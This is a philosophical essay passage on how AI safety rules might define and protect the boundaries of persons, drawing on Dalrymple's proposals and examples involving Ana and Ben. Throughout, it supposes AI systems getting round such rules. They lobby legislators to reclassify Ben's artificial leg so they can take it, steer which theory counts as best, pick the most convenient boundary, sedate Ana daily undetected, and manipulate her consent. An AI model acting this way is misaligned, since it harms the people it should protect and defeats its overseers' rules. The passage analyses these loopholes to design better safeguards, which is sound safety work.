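The neutrality argument shows that people who disagree about composition can write the same rule, but not that the rule would reliably protect people if their boundaries were set by convention. Suppose Ben wears an artificial leg, which is inside his boundary only because his society treats artificial limbs as parts of persons. An AI system that manages a shortage of artificial limbs could persuade legislators to class them as equipment. It could then take his leg without breaking the rule.

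The specification that an AI system follows can fix a conventional boundary, although an objective one may seem safer because no legislature can change which cells keep one another alive. The law that created Wyoming gave its borders as lines of latitude and longitude. A surveyor with a copy would mark the same lines even if most people had come to think the border was somewhere else. Similarly, a specification could protect everything the law counted as part of Ben on a certain date. Later persuasion wouldn't change what the system had to protect, unless somebody revised the specification.

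A specification that refers to an objective boundary can still be manipulated. If it protects "whatever the best scientific theory counts as a person", a system could influence which theory people consider best. The system might also change the facts. If the exclusion postulate is true, for example, a system could in principle end a protected subject by altering only things outside the subject's boundary.

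Lakin also suggests that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal states. If you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, the boundary would disappear. This definition would give Ana the least protection from the systems that understood her best. A specification could avoid this problem by listing forbidden interventions, because cutting into Ana's brain is the same intervention no matter how well the surgeon can predict her thoughts.

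Some conventions are also difficult to change because many people benefit from them. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to persist. The argument is plausible for people who need one another's cooperation, but such norms offer less protection against a system that doesn't need ours. One of the safety problems Dalrymple listed in 2023 was that humans could not be full parties to an agreement between superintelligent systems about their values. He proposed keeping such systems in a box and using only plans that met safety criteria, including respect for "the natural boundaries of humans".

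A fixed specification goes out of date. If doctors invent a new kind of implant, someone has to be able to add it, and whoever can add things can probably remove them. Ammann's thesis examines how specifications can be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect, and proposes research on how groups could deliberate about them. If the main danger is that an AI system will influence the definition of a person, keeping the system out of this process seems more useful than establishing that the boundary is objective, because a mistaken description of an objective boundary would also need revising.

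### If many boundaries are equally good

If several boundaries are equally good, an AI system could choose whichever is most convenient. The eight candidate boundaries around Ana differ in whether they include her pacemaker, her gut bacteria and her phone, and one leaves out all three. A system that had to respect only one acceptable boundary could choose that one, and would then have no direct duty not to interfere with any of the three.

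If a person has more than one objective boundary, a system could still get around a rule that protects her boundary by choosing the one that suits it. The biological criteria for an organism favour several boundaries. Integrated information theory does offer a unique boundary in most cases, but a system that exploited it could take the person's hand, which lies outside that boundary.

A simpler solution is to require the system to respect *every* candidate on an agreed list. The system would then need Ana's agreement to alter the pacemaker, the bacteria or the phone. This creates a margin around her of everything that someone might reasonably count as part of her. The million candidates that differ only in loose skin atoms would cause no difficulty, because the margin would include all those atoms.

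The list of protected boundaries has to be limited. According to universalism, everything in the universe belongs to some fusion that also includes Ana, so a system that respected the boundaries of all those fusions could alter nothing. Margins can also conflict, since on a crowded train even a one-centimetre margin around Ana's skin might overlap Ben's arm. And the system would have to tolerate some small effects. A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue mentions the carbon dioxide in our breath and asks which toxins, and how much of them, someone could give another person before violating a boundary. Someone has to choose a threshold, even if Ana's boundary is perfectly sharp.

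A system could exploit a choice of variables in the same way as a choice of boundaries. If the specification recorded only whether Ana was alive, a system could sedate her every day without registering a violation. So the designers, rather than the system, need to specify which variables to measure, how finely and how often.

Ana's decisions could settle some of the remaining cases. She might want the system to treat her pacemaker as part of her and her phone as ordinary property. Dalrymple illustrates why boundaries need protocols with a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a tumour. An overzealous system with no way to recognise her agreement would stop the scalpel from entering her skin. The rule therefore has to give weight to a person's decisions even if her boundary is completely objective.

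But her say can't be the whole solution. An unconscious patient can't give an opinion, and a system could manipulate a conscious one through her eyes and ears. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* remarks that knowing an attacker can get in only through the expected channels doesn't help very much. If a system far more intelligent than Ana chose everything she read, her agreement would be poor evidence that she controlled what happened to her. One response is to protect a fixed core, such as her living tissue, and allow changes to it only if she agreed to them in circumstances the system didn't arrange. She could then decide about borderline things herself.

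### What exists and who matters

A rule can specify whose boundaries deserve protection without taking a position on which objects exist. Dalrymple agreed, at least as a first approximation, that he meant the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), chiefly humans. He also accepted that animals and plants might count to some degree, and perhaps even nations and institutions. An AI system has to determine whether to protect a foetus, a dog, a person in a permanent coma or another AI system, which it can't do by counting objects. A universalist believes that a dog and a tree together compose a further object, but doesn't conclude that this object has rights. A nihilist, who denies that dogs exist, can still hold that it is wrong to kick simples arranged dogwise.

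Some of the positions do affect how important the rule seems. Someone persuaded by Śāntideva's argument that we ought to prevent suffering wherever it occurs may accept the same description of Ana's boundary but think the boundary has only practical value. If crossing it without Ana's agreement would prevent more suffering than it causes, counting the suffering of people who feel unsafe as a result, they may see no reason to respect it. A believer in personites may doubt that Ana's agreement is enough to justify a painful treatment, because a personite that ends before she recovers would suffer without benefiting. These disagreements are about the moral reasons for the rule, so the engineers can't settle them by writing better code.

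Tononi and Boly's view that only conscious entities genuinely exist makes it harder to separate the two kinds of neutrality. Suppose a computer without feedback displayed a request that an engineer not erase it. On their view, no conscious subject would be making the request, and the engineer would have no single thing to harm. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a system does might disagree on both points. Both sides could still write the same rule for protecting Ana, but they couldn't use it to decide what to do about the computer.
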